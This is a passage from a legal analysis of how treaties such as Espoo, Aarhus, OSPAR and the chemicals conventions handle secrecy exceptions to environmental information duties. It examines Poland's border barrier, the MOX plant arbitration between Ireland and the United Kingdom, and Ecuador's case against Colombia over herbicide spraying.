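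Espoo's inquiry procedure is stronger than the fact-finding provision in the 2001 articles. If a State has received no notification of a listed activity and the two States disagree about whether it is likely to cause significant harm, either may take the question to a commission of three experts. Appendix IV requires both States to give the experts "all relevant documents, facilities and information", and requires the experts to protect anything they receive in confidence. A State could still invoke article 2(8), but it would be harder to show that disclosure to three people bound to secrecy is prejudicial. The commission's opinion is advisory. In 2006, one such commission found that Ukraine's Bystre canal, in the Danube delta, would significantly harm the environment in Romania (Tsybulska, 2026, *Espoo Convention*). Ukraine deepened the canal considerably in 2023, during the war with Russia,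 to export grain.

### Poland's border barrier

In 2022 Poland finished a steel barrier, about 186 kilometres long, on its border with Belarus. Poland accused Belarus of sending migrants across the border to put pressure on the European Union. The barrier crosses the Białowieża Forest, a World Heritage Site that the two countries share. Poland's parliament had passed a special law in 2021 exempting the project from the ordinary building and environmental rules.

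Espoo's Implementation Committee, which reviews whether parties comply, later issued findings and recommendations on Poland. The European Union and its member States responded at a meeting in Geneva in June 2026. According to the text circulated by the Council of the European Union (2026), they backed Poland's "East Shield", a programme of border fortifications, and stressed the need to protect the Union's borders against military and hybrid threats. They also said that "such projects are covered by Article 2(8)". Draft decisions on compliance were already being prepared for the Meeting of the Parties that December.

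The statement relies openly on the secrecy clause, but it refers to projects, whereas article 2(8) refers to information. On the ordinary reading, Poland could have withheld the positions of sensors and patrol routes while telling Belarus how the barrier would affect animals and drainage in the forest. Much of the information about these effects was hardly secret, since the barrier's route was visible from Belarus. Tsybulska, like the Union, reads the clause as an exception for projects related to national security. This reading has some practical appeal, because a government facing an urgent threat may not want to consult the State it regards as the source.

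Other treaties and laws suggest that it is wrong. When governments want to exempt defence projects from environmental procedures, they usually do so expressly. The European Community's 1985 directive on impact assessment excluded projects serving national defence. The 2003 protocol to Espoo, on the assessment of plans and programmes, excludes those whose sole purpose is national defence or civil emergencies. The Union's present directive has one article on defence projects and another on confidential information, and the first would be unnecessary if the second already covered defence projects. The Union and its members make up a majority of Espoo's parties, so their view matters, but under the Vienna Convention, practice guides the interpretation of a treaty only if it establishes the agreement of the parties as a whole.

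Poland might have had a better defence in arguing that its border wall fell outside Espoo's scope. The Convention's list of activities includes motorways, large dams and "deforestation of large areas", but not border walls. An unlisted activity comes under the Convention only if the States concerned agree to treat it as listed. Poland could also have argued that the wall was not a "proposed activity", because its special law left no permit decision of the kind the definition requires. That argument is less attractive, because it would let any State escape Espoo by abolishing its own permits.

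Greenpeace (2022) also argued that citing national security did not release Poland from the Union's rules on protected habitats when it built the barrier, and criticised the European Commission for leaving a complaint from Polish environmental groups unanswered for more than six months. In an account published by the Council of Europe, the Polish government replied that environmental officials had attended every meeting of the team in charge and had recommended ways to limit the damage. Neither point settles what duties Poland had towards Belarus, and a ministry can take environmental advice in private without informing the neighbouring State.

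### Security-sensitive parts of nuclear files

Nuclear power stations are on Espoo's list, and their files contain material that few governments would publish, such as how strong an impact the reactor building can withstand or how guards would respond to an attack. In practice, the compromise over this material resembles article 14 more than article 2(8). Experts working for Austria's environment agency, who have reviewed many reactor projects in neighbouring countries, have accepted that operators cannot publicly discuss protection against terrorist attack in detail. They have asked instead what legal requirements the plant must meet and what consequences a severe accident, whatever its cause, would have abroad.

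The second request is particularly useful because an affected State that knows how much radioactivity might escape, and how fast, can plan evacuations and the distribution of iodine tablets without knowing which wall is weakest. Problems arise when the host excludes the worst release from the file because it considers the accident too unlikely, but that disagreement is about risk and has little to do with secrecy.

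War does not necessarily end such exchanges. In 2024, Ukraine notified its neighbours of its plan to complete two reactors at the Khmelnytskyi plant. Tsybulska reports that Ukrainian officials met Polish experts online in January 2026, supplied materials and answered questions, and that both sides then treated the consultations as finished. She mentions no dispute over withheld information. But Poland was a friendly neighbour, and Ukraine had good reason to maintain that relationship.

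### The Aarhus Convention's stricter rules

The Aarhus Convention of 1998 gives members of the public a right to environmental information held by public authorities. Although it opens files to everybody, it leaves less room for secrecy than a treaty that opens them to a single foreign government. Article 4(4), as printed in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Convention on Access to Information, Public Participation in Decision-Making* (2005), lists grounds on which an authority may refuse a request, including national defence, public security, commercial confidentiality and intellectual property, and restricts those grounds in several ways.

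The authority must show that disclosure "would adversely affect" the protected interest. Commercial information qualifies only if the law protects it for the sake of a legitimate economic interest, so the commercial ground includes a harm test, which Espoo lacks. The authority must interpret every ground for refusal restrictively and take into account the public interest served by disclosure. If it can separate the secret parts from the rest, it must release the rest. It must give reasons for a refusal, normally within a month, and the applicant can challenge the refusal before a court or another independent body.

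Applicants do not have to explain why they want the information, and authorities may not discriminate by citizenship or residence. A farmer in the affected State can therefore write directly to the regulator in the State of origin, if that State is a party. The farmer may then have a stronger claim to parts of the file than their own government has under Espoo. This right is limited because the authority need only disclose what it holds, although article 5 requires States to set up systems that inform authorities about activities which may significantly affect the environment.

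The Convention treats defence more generously elsewhere. Article 6 gives the public a say in decisions on listed projects, but a State may exempt a defence project, if its national law allows, when it "deems" that public participation would harm the project's purpose. The clause is self-judging and exempts the project itself, which is the effect the European Union claimed for article 2(8) of Espoo. The secrecy grounds in article 4 apply even to the duty to release information immediately when there is an imminent threat to health.

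The Aarhus Convention's Compliance Committee hears complaints from the public as well as from States. *Case Law of the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (Schneider and Andrusevych, 2026) collects its main findings and regards those endorsed by the parties as legally binding. Article 15 of the Convention describes the procedure as "non-judicial and consultative", but findings that all the parties have endorsed are at least strong evidence of what the Convention means.

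In a case about a proposed gold mine at Roșia Montană in Romania, the Committee considered whether intellectual property law could keep environmental impact studies from the public. It found in 2008 that developers commission such studies for the public file, so neither the developer nor the author should be able to use intellectual property to keep them secret. In its view, studies should normally be disclosed in full, with parts removed only exceptionally. This is a sensible answer to the problem created by article 14's loose reference to information "concerning intellectual property".

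In another case, about the European Investment Bank's financing of a power station at Vlora in Albania, the Committee found that not every commercial harm justifies refusing disclosure. An authority must disclose information if the public interest in disclosure is significant and the harm relatively small. Espoo does not require this weighing, so a State can protect a trivial secret even when the danger to its neighbour is great.

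### Information that companies cannot keep secret

Aarhus goes further for emissions. Under article 4(4)(d), an authority must disclose information on emissions that is relevant to protecting the environment, even if it is commercially confidential. This is an override rule, because the authority does not weigh the company's interest. For the other grounds for refusal, the authority need only take into account whether the information relates to emissions, so an army can still argue that publishing what its factory releases would damage national defence.

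European Union law applies the rule through a 2003 directive on access to environmental information and a 2006 regulation covering the Union's own institutions. The directive extends the override to several other grounds for refusing disclosure, such as the confidentiality of official proceedings, but not to national defence, public security or intellectual property. On 23 November 2016 the EU Court of Justice ruled on the scope of the override in two cases about pesticides.

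In the first, *Bayer CropScience*, a Dutch bee-protection foundation asked for studies submitted to obtain authorisation for products containing the insecticide imidacloprid. Bayer objected that publication would reveal commercial secrets. The Court held that "emissions" cover more than what comes out of factory chimneys and pipes. Spraying a pesticide is an emission if the release is actual or foreseeable under normal or realistic conditions of use. Authorities must disclose information on the nature, composition, quantity, date and place of the release, and on its medium- and long-term effects, including studies of residues and drift. This includes laboratory studies that reflect realistic use, but not tests at doses far above the authorised maximum, because those concern hypothetical releases.

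The second case, *Commission v Stichting Greenpeace Nederland*, concerned the weedkiller glyphosate. Environmental groups wanted parts of an official assessment that described impurities in the substance and the composition of products containing it. A lower court had ordered disclosure because the information had a sufficiently direct link to emissions. The Court of Justice set that judgment aside because almost any fact about a chemical has some link to its eventual release, so such a broad test would leave little protection for commercial secrets. The case returned to the lower court, which upheld the Commission's refusal in 2018. In 2019 the same court held that studies of glyphosate's toxicity and carcinogenic properties did relate to emissions, and annulled the European Food Safety Authority's refusals to release them.

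The distinction between these cases is workable, though not always easy to apply. Facts about what enters the environment and what it does there are public, while facts about how a company makes the product can remain secret unless they also describe the release. A downstream neighbour is usually concerned with the first kind.

Global chemicals treaties have a simpler override. Article 9(5) of the Stockholm Convention of 2001, on persistent organic pollutants such as DDT, provides that information on the health and safety of humans and the environment "shall not be regarded as confidential". The Minamata Convention of 2013, on mercury, repeats the rule in article 17(5). Both let the parties protect other confidential information as they mutually agree. Neither rule is limited to commercial secrecy, so a neighbouring State could argue that they also defeat national security claims, although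 the drafters were mainly concerned with the chemical industry.

These rules remove an excuse for withholding information that a State is otherwise supposed to exchange. They do not create a general duty to hand over every safety study, and States could still dispute whether "health and safety" information includes, for example, a formula that a doctor would need to treat a poisoned worker. The Rotterdam Convention of 1998, on trade in hazardous chemicals, reduces that uncertainty by listing information that parties may not treat as confidential, including hazard classifications, safety advice and summaries of toxicity tests. The manufacturer can withhold the full test reports, but the importing State still learns how the substance affects people.

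Minamata also combines an override of confidentiality with a limit on scope. Its list of mercury products to be phased out excludes those essential for civil protection and military uses. A State can therefore keep making such a product after the civilian equivalent has left the market, but it cannot treat information about the product's health effects as confidential for the purposes of the Convention.

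## The MOX plant arbitration between Ireland and the United Kingdom

In 2001 Ireland began an arbitration to obtain commercial information about a nuclear fuel plant at Sellafield, on the English coast of the Irish Sea. The United Kingdom had withheld the information to protect the plant's owner. The tribunal did not decide how far a State may keep its industry's secrets from a neighbour, because two of the three arbitrators held that the treaty on which Ireland relied did not cover the information.

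The treaty was the 1992 Convention for the Protection of the Marine Environment of the North-East Atlantic, usually called OSPAR after the Oslo and Paris conventions it replaced. *Proceedings pursuant to the OSPAR Convention* (United Nations, 2003) contains the award of 2 July 2003 and separate opinions by two arbitrators, who disagreed with different parts of it.

### Why the plant needed an economic case

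British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), which the British government wholly owned, built the plant to make mixed oxide (MOX) fuel for nuclear reactors from plutonium and uranium. Construction ended in 1996, but BNFL could not start production without official approval. Under the law of the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), a State had to justify any new practice that exposed people to radiation by showing that its economic, social or other benefits outweighed the harm to health. The expected profits were therefore part of the legal case for letting the plant discharge radioactive waste.

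The UK Environment Agency hired PA Consulting in 1997 to review BNFL's economic case. A second firm, Arthur D. Little, reviewed a revised case in 2001, after workers at an older MOX facility on the site had falsified measurements of fuel pellets. Each firm wrote a full report for the government and a redacted version for the public.

In its written defence, the United Kingdom denied that BNFL had simply chosen the redactions. PA and Arthur D. Little each had to form their own view of what was commercially sensitive, and when BNFL objected to how much Arthur D. Little proposed to publish, ministers made the final decision. In 1999 ministers had also restored some of the material missing from PA's report. The process was fairly careful, although the restorations suggest that the first redactions had gone too far. The government also owned BNFL, whose profits it was protecting, and Ireland thought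 this called for particularly close scrutiny.

Arthur D. Little expected a net benefit of £199 million to £216 million over the plant's life, excluding the roughly £470 million spent on building it. Ireland (2002) complained in its written case that the plant would never recover that cost. But excluding money already spent is a normal way to decide whether to use an existing plant, and the English courts rejected a challenge by two environmental groups that objected to this approach. The government approved MOX production in October 2001.

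### What the United Kingdom withheld

Ireland sorted the redactions into fourteen categories, which fall into three groups:

- **Production:** estimated annual capacity, the time needed to reach it, maximum throughput, the plant's life span and the number of employees
- **The market:** sales volumes, the probability of higher sales, the probability of winning contracts to recycle "significant quantities" of fuel, estimated demand, the price of MOX fuel, and whether customers had signed firm contracts
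- **Plutonium and transport:** the percentage of plutonium already on site, the arrangements for moving plutonium to Sellafield and MOX away from it, and the likely number of these transports

Few of these items describe the sea, but Ireland explained why it wanted them. It accepted that, on the limited information available, discharges from the MOX plant alone would be relatively low. It was more worried about THORP, a plant on the same site that separates plutonium from spent nuclear fuel and discharges much more. If BNFL sold more MOX, Ireland expected THORP to process more spent fuel to supply the plutonium. No British reactor used MOX at the time, so the fuel would also have to leave by ship through the Irish Sea. Figures for sales, throughput and life span would help Ireland estimate how much radioactive material would enter or cross the sea, and for how many years.

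Ireland also wanted to check whether the consultants had allowed for the costs of safety, accident insurance and any protective measures the Irish government might have to take. It hoped to use this information to judge whether the United Kingdom was complying with OSPAR, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and Euratom law.

The United Kingdom replied that the reports contained no figures for the cost of meeting safety standards, that Arthur D. Little had left transport costs out of its analysis, and that nobody had removed any information about THORP. If so, the full reports would have answered fewer of Ireland's questions than Ireland assumed, but the production and sales figures would still have helped it estimate THORP's workload for itself.

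The United Kingdom justified secrecy as a way to protect BNFL's bargaining power. In a letter of September 2001, the Foreign Office's legal adviser argued that customers who knew the plant's capacity could hold out for lower prices, because a manufacturer may sell cheaply to keep its plant busy. The adviser also argued that disclosure could let competitors pursue sales that BNFL had forecast but not yet secured, and that even the number of voyages might help them work out BNFL's pattern of supply.

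Ireland answered that there was no competition to protect. According to its expert, Gordon MacKerron, BNFL's MOX customers were utilities that already had contracts for it to reprocess their spent fuel, so they could not easily take their plutonium elsewhere. BNFL had also published similar figures for THORP, including its life span, workforce and the value of its orders. The United Kingdom named Cogema of France and Belgonucléaire of Belgium as competitors, and said that Japan and the United States were planning their own plants. The secrecy claim largely depended on the factual question of whether customers could switch suppliers, and the tribunal made no finding on it.

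### Whether a State owes the information or only a procedure

Article 9(1) of OSPAR obliges each State to ensure that its authorities are required to make the information defined in article 9(2) available within two months to anyone who makes a reasonable request. The person requesting it need not prove an interest. Article 9(3) preserves the State's right to provide for refusals on several grounds, including national defence, public security and, in paragraph (d), "commercial and industrial confidentiality, including intellectual property". A State that refuses must give reasons, but article 9 does not expressly require it to share whatever it still can.

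Ireland was using a right that belongs to the general public. If article 9 entitled Ireland to the sales figures, BNFL's competitors could presumably have requested them too. This made the dispute harder to settle than one over a confidential notification between governments.

The United Kingdom first argued that article 9(1) only required it to set up a domestic system for handling requests, which it had done through regulations in 1992. It said that anyone who disagreed with a refusal had to go to the English courts. The tribunal unanimously held that it had jurisdiction and that Ireland's claims were admissible, and it treated the British objection as a question about what article 9(1) means.

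Gavan Griffith, appointed by Ireland, and Lord Mustill, appointed by the United Kingdom, rejected the objection. They held that article 9(1) requires a result, so the State must actually disclose information that falls within article 9(2) and outside the exceptions. They relied on the words "shall ensure", which are stronger than the treaty's wording where States need only establish a system. Article 9(3) expressly mentions national law, so they saw no reason to read the same limit into article 9(1). They added that a State is answerable to other States for its authorities' actions as well as for the quality of its legislation.

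The chairman, Michael Reisman, disagreed in a separate declaration. He argued that Ireland's reading ignored the wording that required "competent authorities" to act, which showed that the drafters had left individual requests to national institutions. An international tribunal, he said, could still check whether the national system met the treaty's standards, such as the two-month limit and the ban on unreasonable charges. Reisman also doubted that the drafters would have combined a two-month deadline with a remedy as slow as arbitration between States. The case took just over two years, according to the dates in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *OSPAR Arbitration (Ireland v. United Kingdom)*, which gives this point some support.

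The majority's view is nevertheless more useful to a neighbouring State. Ireland could not have enforced OSPAR itself in the English courts, because Parliament had not made it part of English law. On Reisman's reading, a State with sound legislation could wrongly refuse a particular request without having to answer for it before an international tribunal.

### Why the tribunal rejected the request

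Ireland won on article 9(1) but lost the case on article 9(2). Lord Mustill was in the majority on both articles, with Griffith on article 9(1) and with Reisman on article 9(2), where Griffith dissented.

Article 9(2) covers "any available information" on three subjects: the state of the maritime area that OSPAR protects, activities "adversely affecting or likely to affect" that area, and measures that States introduce under the Convention. The majority read "available" to mean that a State need not gather new information for the person asking. That limit did not matter here, because the government already had both reports. Ireland's difficulty was connecting a sales forecast with the condition of the sea.

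Ireland argued that the reports formed part of the decision to let the plant operate. Its counsel said that without the Arthur D. Little report, there would be no discharges from the plant into the Irish Sea. The majority called this a theory of "inclusive causality", under which anything that contributes to an activity, however remotely, counts as part of it. The majority accepted that States could adopt such a theory in a treaty, but held that the words "adversely" and "likely" showed that the drafters of OSPAR had not done so.

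This reasoning is not very convincing, because "adversely" and "likely" describe the effect that an activity must have on the sea, not how closely a piece of information must relate to the activity. Even if only harmful activities count, a forecast of the plant's MOX output may still be information on one of them.

The majority had a simpler argument in the ordinary meaning of the text. OSPAR is about pollution of the sea, and article 9 is not a general freedom of information law. In ordinary usage, the price of fuel is not information on the state of the maritime area or on discharges into it. The United Kingdom had warned that a looser reading would expose to disclosure all the affairs of any business with some effect on the sea. The majority concluded that Ireland had not shown that the fourteen categories were information on the state of the maritime area or, even if they were, that they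 were likely to affect it adversely.

The majority assessed the redactions by category and did not examine the missing passages, which it said would be necessary only under the confidentiality exception. This simplified the decision, but it also meant that Ireland was refused the number of plutonium shipments along with the price of fuel. Shipping plutonium across the Irish Sea is an activity in the maritime area, and an accident could pollute that area, so there was a much stronger case for applying article 9(2) to the number of voyages than to the price. Ireland may have contributed to this outcome by urging the tribunal to consider the information as a whole. A narrower claim to the shipping, throughput and life span figures might have been more successful.

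Ireland also relied on the Aarhus Convention, whose definition of environmental information expressly includes economic analyses used in environmental decisions, but neither State had ratified it. The majority refused to apply treaties that did not yet bind the parties, though it accepted that Ireland might have succeeded under some of them. Griffith pointed out that a European directive with a similar definition had entered into force in February 2003, after the hearing but before the award. He thought the majority should at least have considered it.

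### Griffith's dissent

Griffith first argued from the grammar of article 9(2) that the majority had treated all three kinds of information as information "on the state of the maritime area", although those words describe only the first. He was plainly right, since the part about measures that States introduce under the Convention does not mention the maritime area. He also objected to "inclusive causality", a phrase that neither side had used and that he could not find in textbooks, dictionaries or legal databases.

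Griffith's main argument relied on the justification test in Euratom law, which allowed the discharge of radioactive material only if the benefits outweighed the harm. He agreed with the United Kingdom that the relevant activity was the discharge, rather than everything that happened at the plant. But the reports supplied the evidence of economic benefit, and he reasoned that if the public could see only the harm, it could not judge whether the government had weighed the two properly. This link between the reports and the discharge is much closer than the one the majority rejected, because it depends on a legal test that the government had to apply before allowing the discharges. The argument would not extend to every commercial document about a polluting business.

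Griffith also argued that the reports concerned a measure that the United Kingdom had introduced in accordance with the OSPAR Convention, which requires States to authorise or regulate discharges into the sea. The reports were part of the process that led to approval. After the hearing, the tribunal had asked both sides for their views on this part of article 9(2), but the majority said little about it because both sides still regarded the part on harmful activities as the critical one.

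On the burden of proof, Griffith objected that the majority had faulted Ireland for failing to prove that harm was likely, a point the two States had hardly argued. The States had concentrated on whether the reports were connected closely enough with the discharges. The United Kingdom called the discharges very small, but it had carried out the justification process because they involved some detriment. Griffith wrote that if the majority thought the likelihood of harm was decisive, it should have invited further submissions. The criticism is fair, particularly as the tribunal had invited further submissions on another point.

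Griffith went further and placed the burden on the United Kingdom to prove that harm was unlikely. He relied on the precautionary principle in article 2 of OSPAR, which requires States to take preventive measures when there are reasonable grounds for concern, even without conclusive evidence of cause and effect. This part of the dissent is weaker, because article 2 sets out when States must act against pollution and does not mention the burden of proof in a dispute over documents. His narrower point, that "likely" requires a probability of harm and not proof that harm will occur, is easier to accept and might have been enough for Ireland to succeed.

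### The confidentiality claim that nobody decided

Griffith would have held that both reports fell within article 9(2), but he did not say that Ireland should have received them in full. He would have called a further hearing on whether commercial confidentiality justified the redactions. In his view, the drafters had chosen a broad definition of information and dealt with business secrets in the exceptions, so the majority should not have used the definition to exclude commercial material. An English judge had taken the same approach in a case about the contract for a toll motorway near Birmingham.

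At the hearing in October 2002, the two sides had agreed to leave confidentiality until later. The case would end if the United Kingdom won on either of its other arguments; otherwise, the tribunal would hold another hearing. Because the majority accepted the United Kingdom's argument on article 9(2), it held that Ireland's complaint about article 9(3)(d) "does not arise".

Ireland's request failed because the information fell outside the treaty's definition, so the tribunal did not test any exception. The award is therefore not authority for the view that commercial confidentiality prevails over a neighbour's request. The two States disagreed sharply about how an exception should be tested. The United Kingdom wanted the tribunal to ask only whether it had acted within its permitted discretion. Ireland wanted the United Kingdom to justify each omission by identifying the competitors and the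 market, showing that disclosure would do serious harm, and explaining why the public interest did not outweigh that harm. Ireland also suggested that the United Kingdom could replace some exact figures with totals or ranges. Because the definition already excluded the information, the United Kingdom had to prove none of this. A similar definition in an AI treaty could exclude a developer's commercial plans before anyone had to claim a trade secret.

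The tribunal showed that it could handle secret material. It obtained the unredacted reports and let a few of Ireland's independent lawyers read them at its registry in The Hague once they had signed confidentiality undertakings. The lawyers could not copy the reports or pass on the information, which Ireland's government had spent years requesting. The United Kingdom also wanted to ban note-taking, but the tribunal allowed notes if they were handed in and destroyed after the hearing. Ireland at first also asked for its Attorney General to have access, but dropped the request. The tribunal did not let MacKerron see the reports, although he was the expert best placed to say whether the figures would help a competitor.

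### The order to exchange information

Ireland had meanwhile begun a second case, under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, about pollution from the plant and the movement of radioactive material. It asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to stop the plant from starting until arbitrators could hear that case. On 3 December 2001 the tribunal declined, but ordered the two States to cooperate by exchanging further information about the "possible consequences for the Irish Sea" of commissioning the plant, monitoring the risks, and devising measures to prevent pollution as appropriate.

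The order was in one respect more useful to Ireland than article 9 of OSPAR proved to be. It covered information relevant to possible consequences, so Ireland did not first have to prove that the plant was likely to harm the sea. An estimate of annual shipments would qualify quite easily, while the price of fuel probably would not. The exchange was also between governments, which could agree to keep the information confidential. But the order did not require the United Kingdom to hand over any particular document or settle what either State could withhold as secret.

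The dispute over the number of shipments shows how much the form of disclosure mattered. The United Kingdom regarded the number as commercially confidential and security-sensitive, but offered it to Ireland in confidence in November 2001 and again in April and May 2002. Ireland replied that it would like to discuss the information but did not accept that it was commercially confidential. This was consistent with Ireland's claim that the public had a right to the figure, which accepting confidentiality might have weakened, but it left Ireland without a number that could have helped it plan for accidents.

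No tribunal decided whether the plant breached the law of the sea. In 2006 the European Court of Justice held that Ireland should not have taken the dispute outside the European Union's courts, and Ireland later withdrew the case.

### Whether the environmental data were already public

The United Kingdom also argued that Ireland already had the information that mattered for the sea. It said that information about the effects of MOX production had been public for many years and that Ireland did not dispute British estimates of the radiation doses. In 1997 the European Commission had reviewed British data on the plant and concluded that normal operation would expose people in other member States to a negligible dose, and that the doses from an accident of the size it considered would not be significant for health. The nearest point in Ireland was 184 kilometres from the plant.

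For routine discharges from the MOX plant itself, this is a good defence. If Ireland had wanted more detail about them, it could have asked for discharge data, which would have fitted article 9(2) far better than a consultant's view of the fuel market. However, the information the United Kingdom had published was incomplete. Ireland pointed out that BNFL's 1993 environmental statement gave the volume of liquid waste, about 107 cubic metres a year, but not which radioactive substances it would contain or in what quantities. According to Griffith, nobody had updated the statement since.

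The defence is weaker for THORP and the shipments, because their effects depended on how much MOX the plant would make and for how long. Ireland could not work out from a dose estimate for the MOX plant how many extra shipments would cross the Irish Sea. Some of the missing figures would have helped it do so, while others, such as the probability of winning particular contracts, would have added little. The majority recorded the argument about public data but did not rely on it, so it never had to separate the useful figures from the rest.

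Ireland's doubts about the economic case proved justified. The plant never came close to its intended maximum of 120 tonnes a year, and its owner announced in 2011 that it would close. The plant's low output does not show that the redactions concealed a danger to the sea, because it also meant that the plant needed less plutonium from THORP and fewer ships than Ireland had feared.

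## Colombia's undisclosed herbicide mixture

On 31 March 2008 Ecuador sued Colombia in the International Court of Justice over herbicide that aircraft had sprayed near their border on coca, the plant used to make cocaine. Ecuador said that the spray had drifted across the border and harmed people, crops and animals, and that Colombia had never told it exactly what the aircraft were spraying. Ecuador wanted information about the substance it feared, which is much closer to what the drafters of article 14 had in mind than the information Ireland had sought about the market for a nuclear fuel.

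The two States settled in 2013, shortly before the hearings, so the Court made no findings. The record consists largely of their written arguments, in which each had a strong incentive to portray the other's conduct unfavorably.

### What Colombia had disclosed

In its first pleading, Ecuador (2009) told the Court that after nearly nine years it "still does not even know the chemical composition" of the spray. Colombia (2010) replied that the composition had been public since 2001. Both were partly right because they meant different things by "composition".

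Colombia had published a formula for its herbicide mixture. In 2001 its environment ministry issued a resolution naming two products, Roundup and Cosmo-Flux 411F. A second resolution, printed in the official gazette in 2003, gave the dose per hectare as 10.4 litres of Roundup, 0.25 litres of Cosmo-Flux and 13 litres of water. Roundup is a weedkiller whose active ingredient is glyphosate, and Cosmo-Flux is a Colombian additive that helps glyphosate enter the leaf. Ecuador knew the product names by 2 July 2001, when it mentioned both in a diplomatic note, along with POEA, a surfactant (a detergent-like ingredient) in Roundup.

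The recipe did not, however, list the ingredients of the two products. By Colombia's figures, the herbicide was 41% glyphosate salt and 59% "inert" ingredients, a term for everything except the active ingredient, whether harmful or not. The herbicide made up 44% of the mixture, so these other ingredients were about a quarter of the spray, though some of that was presumably water. Colombia identified one of them as POEA. In its second pleading, Ecuador (2011) objected that POEA is a family of chemicals of varying toxicity, and that Colombia's own expert had called it only the predominant surfactant. Colombia gave the general type of Cosmo-Flux's main substance but no full list of its ingredients.

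Colombia's best answer was that Ecuador's agriculture ministry had registered Cosmo-Flux, so shops there could sell it too. Colombia also said that the rules of the Andean Community, to which both States belong, require publication of any pesticide ingredient that is at all toxic. Ecuador could have checked its own files or had a shop-bought bottle tested, so its claim of ignorance about Cosmo-Flux is hard to accept in full. But testing a bottle would not have shown what was in an aircraft's tank on a given day.

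Even the identity of the herbicide was in doubt. Colombia told Ecuador in 2001 and 2002 that it was using Roundup Ultra, but told the Court that since 2000 it had used only Roundup SL and, later, GLY-41. Ecuador obtained documents from the US Environmental Protection Agency that named another product, Roundup Export, whose label carried a warning of irreversible eye damage. Manufacturers sometimes sell similar formulations under different names, so the discrepancy does not prove that Colombia lied. Differences between the products could still matter, since Colombia acknowledged that it had switched to GLY-41 partly to prevent eye irritation in the workers who prepared the mixture.

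### The grounds for refusing

Colombia seldom gave a reason that would count as a secrecy exception. The main exchanges, mostly as Ecuador described them, were these:

| Date | Information sought | Response | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2001 | Substances used and areas sprayed | A defence of Colombia's anti-drug policy | None |
| 2003 | Composition of Cosmo-Flux, for an audit by Colombia's own Comptroller General | Not available | Intellectual property |
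| February to April 2004 | Flight paths, altitude and wind on past missions | Confirmation of spray campaigns in 2002 and 2003, without flight records | None |
| April 2007 | Composition of the mixture | Not open to discussion | Colombia's internal affairs |
| April 2007 | An environmental impact study | An offer to try to obtain and send it | Would send it only if it was not classified |

Colombia's own auditor, the Comptroller General, recorded the only clear claim of commercial secrecy. It reported that the composition of Cosmo-Flux was unavailable "based on the argument that it constitutes information protected under intellectual property rights", in a passage that does not identify who made the argument. This is hard to reconcile with Colombia's position that everything was public. The argument would fit the intellectual property ground in article 14, but by Ecuador's account of the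 diplomatic correspondence, Colombia never raised it with Ecuador. Colombia could hardly raise it in Court, where it denied that the formula was secret.

The US Environmental Protection Agency, which reviewed the programme for the State Department, also withheld ingredients. Its published reports replaced the names of one component of the herbicide and the main components of Cosmo-Flux with a note that the information might be entitled to confidential treatment. The agency evidently knew what they were, because it warned that one unnamed component of Cosmo-Flux could irritate the skin and eyes. According to Colombia, it had also found all the ingredients acceptable for use on food crops. The United States, which was helping to pay for the spraying, therefore knew more about the mixture than Ecuador did.

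Colombia invoked national security to justify the spraying itself. It had suspended spraying flights within 10 kilometres of the border in December 2005, at Ecuador's request, and resumed them a year later after coca growing in that strip rose by 72%. It told Ecuador that the crops financed "narco-terrorism". In Ecuador's account, Colombia came closest to citing security as a reason for withholding information in its 2007 remark about classified studies. Ecuador never received the study in question.

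Colombia could most plausibly have invoked security to withhold advance notice of flights, since armed groups might fire on the aircraft. That justification would be much weaker for records of completed flights. In August 2004, Colombia agreed to notify Ecuador "by the fastest means" when spraying took place near the border, so it apparently thought it could manage the danger.

The "internal affairs" ground comes from the Ecuadorian delegation's own note of the April 2007 meeting. Colombia replied in Court that the note recorded a discussion of the mixture's composition, not a request for it, and that Ecuador had known the formula since 2001. If Colombia did give this ground at the meeting, it was denying that Ecuador had any right to ask, rather than relying on an exception to the duty to inform or a limit on its scope. On that view, no State would ever owe another a warning about activities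 on its own territory.

Secrecy does not explain every gap in Colombia's disclosure either. Ecuador had been asking for an environmental impact assessment since July 2000, and in December 2003 Colombia's foreign minister replied that no agency had a document with that title. Colombia later argued that its Environmental Management Plan, which it said it had sent in November 2003, was equivalent under Colombian law. Ecuador answered that such a plan manages harmful effects but does not predict them, which would mean that Colombia had no assessment to withhold.

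### Why a general description was not enough

Colombia described the mixture in general terms, much as the International Law Commission's commentary on article 14 suggests. In July 2001 it assured Ecuador that studies had shown its products to have no harmful effects, that both countries used them on bananas and flowers, and that the herbicide was about as toxic as baby shampoo. But a general description is of little use to a neighbour when the State of origin denies any risk, and Ecuador needed the details to check whether Colombia's assurances were true.

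Ecuador first needed to know how toxic the spray was. A 2005 study for the Organization of American States, which Colombia had requested and relied on in Court, found that the surfactants determined the formulation's toxicity and that many of them were more toxic than glyphosate. Colombia's own expert thought surfactants were probably the key factor in any symptoms in people. A doctor in a border village would therefore most want to know about the surfactants, which were the ingredients Colombia described least precisely.

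A sample from the tank would have provided much of the information needed to assess the mixture's effects, because a laboratory can test a mixture on animals or plants without knowing its ingredients. The laboratory could also have identified the ingredients, so protecting any real trade secret would have depended on a promise of confidentiality. In 2006 a United Nations mission proposed five studies, including one on the toxicity of the actual mixture. Colombia objected that it had agreed only to research on future spraying, and nobody carried out the studies.

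Ecuador also had to know how much spray was likely to arrive, which it could not work out from a description of the chemicals alone. Both States accepted that drift depends on the aircraft's speed and height, the size of the droplets, the dose and the weather. Whatever its toxicity, a mixture could reach farms across the river if released too high on a windy day, but might not if released low in still air.

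The dates and places of spraying mattered because evidence had to be collected quickly. By Colombia's own account, glyphosate dissipates within a few weeks. In November 2004 Colombia informed Ecuador that spraying near the border had resumed and would continue until the end of December, but did not say where or on which days. Several weeks after the December flights, Ecuadorian officials visited two border communities to look for effects and could not collect any evidence. Colombia maintained that Ecuador's own authorities had found no damage up to December 2004 and that their water tests had detected no glyphosate. Prompt notice of each flight would have made such tests far more convincing, which would have helped Colombia's case if Colombia was right.

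### Flight records from the United States

In April 2004 Colombia told Ecuador that it kept records of its spray flights, but according to Ecuador, Colombia never shared them. Equipment on the aircraft automatically recorded position, speed, altitude and the rate of spraying. The United States, which financed much of the programme and paid the private company DynCorp to supply the pilots, had a copy of the flight records.

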